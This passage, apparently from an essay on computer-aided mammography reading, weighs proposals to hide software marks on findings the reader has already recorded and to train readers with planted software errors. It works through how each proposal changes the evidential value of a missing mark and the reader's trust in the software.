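Another proposal is to leave out marks on findings that the reader has already recorded. Alberdi and colleagues suggest this to reduce her workload, but it would also mean that a missing mark would no longer be evidence about those findings, since the software would leave them unmarked whether or not it considered them suspicious. In the earlier example, a missing mark lowered the chance of cancer from 10% to 1.4%. Under this rule, the chance would stay at 10%. But the reader would lose useful evidence, and would recall many healthy women whom a missing mark would have helped her clear.

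The rule works only if she also records the findings she has considered and dismissed. Otherwise the software may mark one of these, and she may change her mind because of the mark. Alberdi and colleagues warn that recording every finding may be too cumbersome for a busy reader. An eye tracker could instead record where she has looked, and the software could hide its marks there. But she may have looked at a cancer without recognising it, and the software would then hide a mark that might have made her look again. In Kundel and Nodine's original figures for chest X-rays, readers had looked at 70% of the nodules they missed, so such an aid could help with only the other 30%.

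Alberdi and colleagues also suggest changing how readers respond to the cue by reminding them that the software makes mistakes. Trainers could show readers examples of its errors, much as flight simulators give pilots far more mechanical failures than they would meet in real life. Alberdi and colleagues think that occasionally adding fictitious cases with known software errors to readers' normal workload would probably work better but be more controversial.

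Planted errors could give readers practice that real errors are too rare to provide. If four women in 1,000 have cancer and the software misses 10% of cancers, a reader will see one unmarked cancer in about 2,500 cases, and may never learn that she missed it. Planting five more, and telling her the answer after each one, would give her regular practice at finding cancers the software hasn't marked. But she would then see the software miss six cancers out of 15, or 40%. Unless she knew that the service had inflated the error rate, she might trust the software too little and recall women she would have cleared had she known its true error rate.
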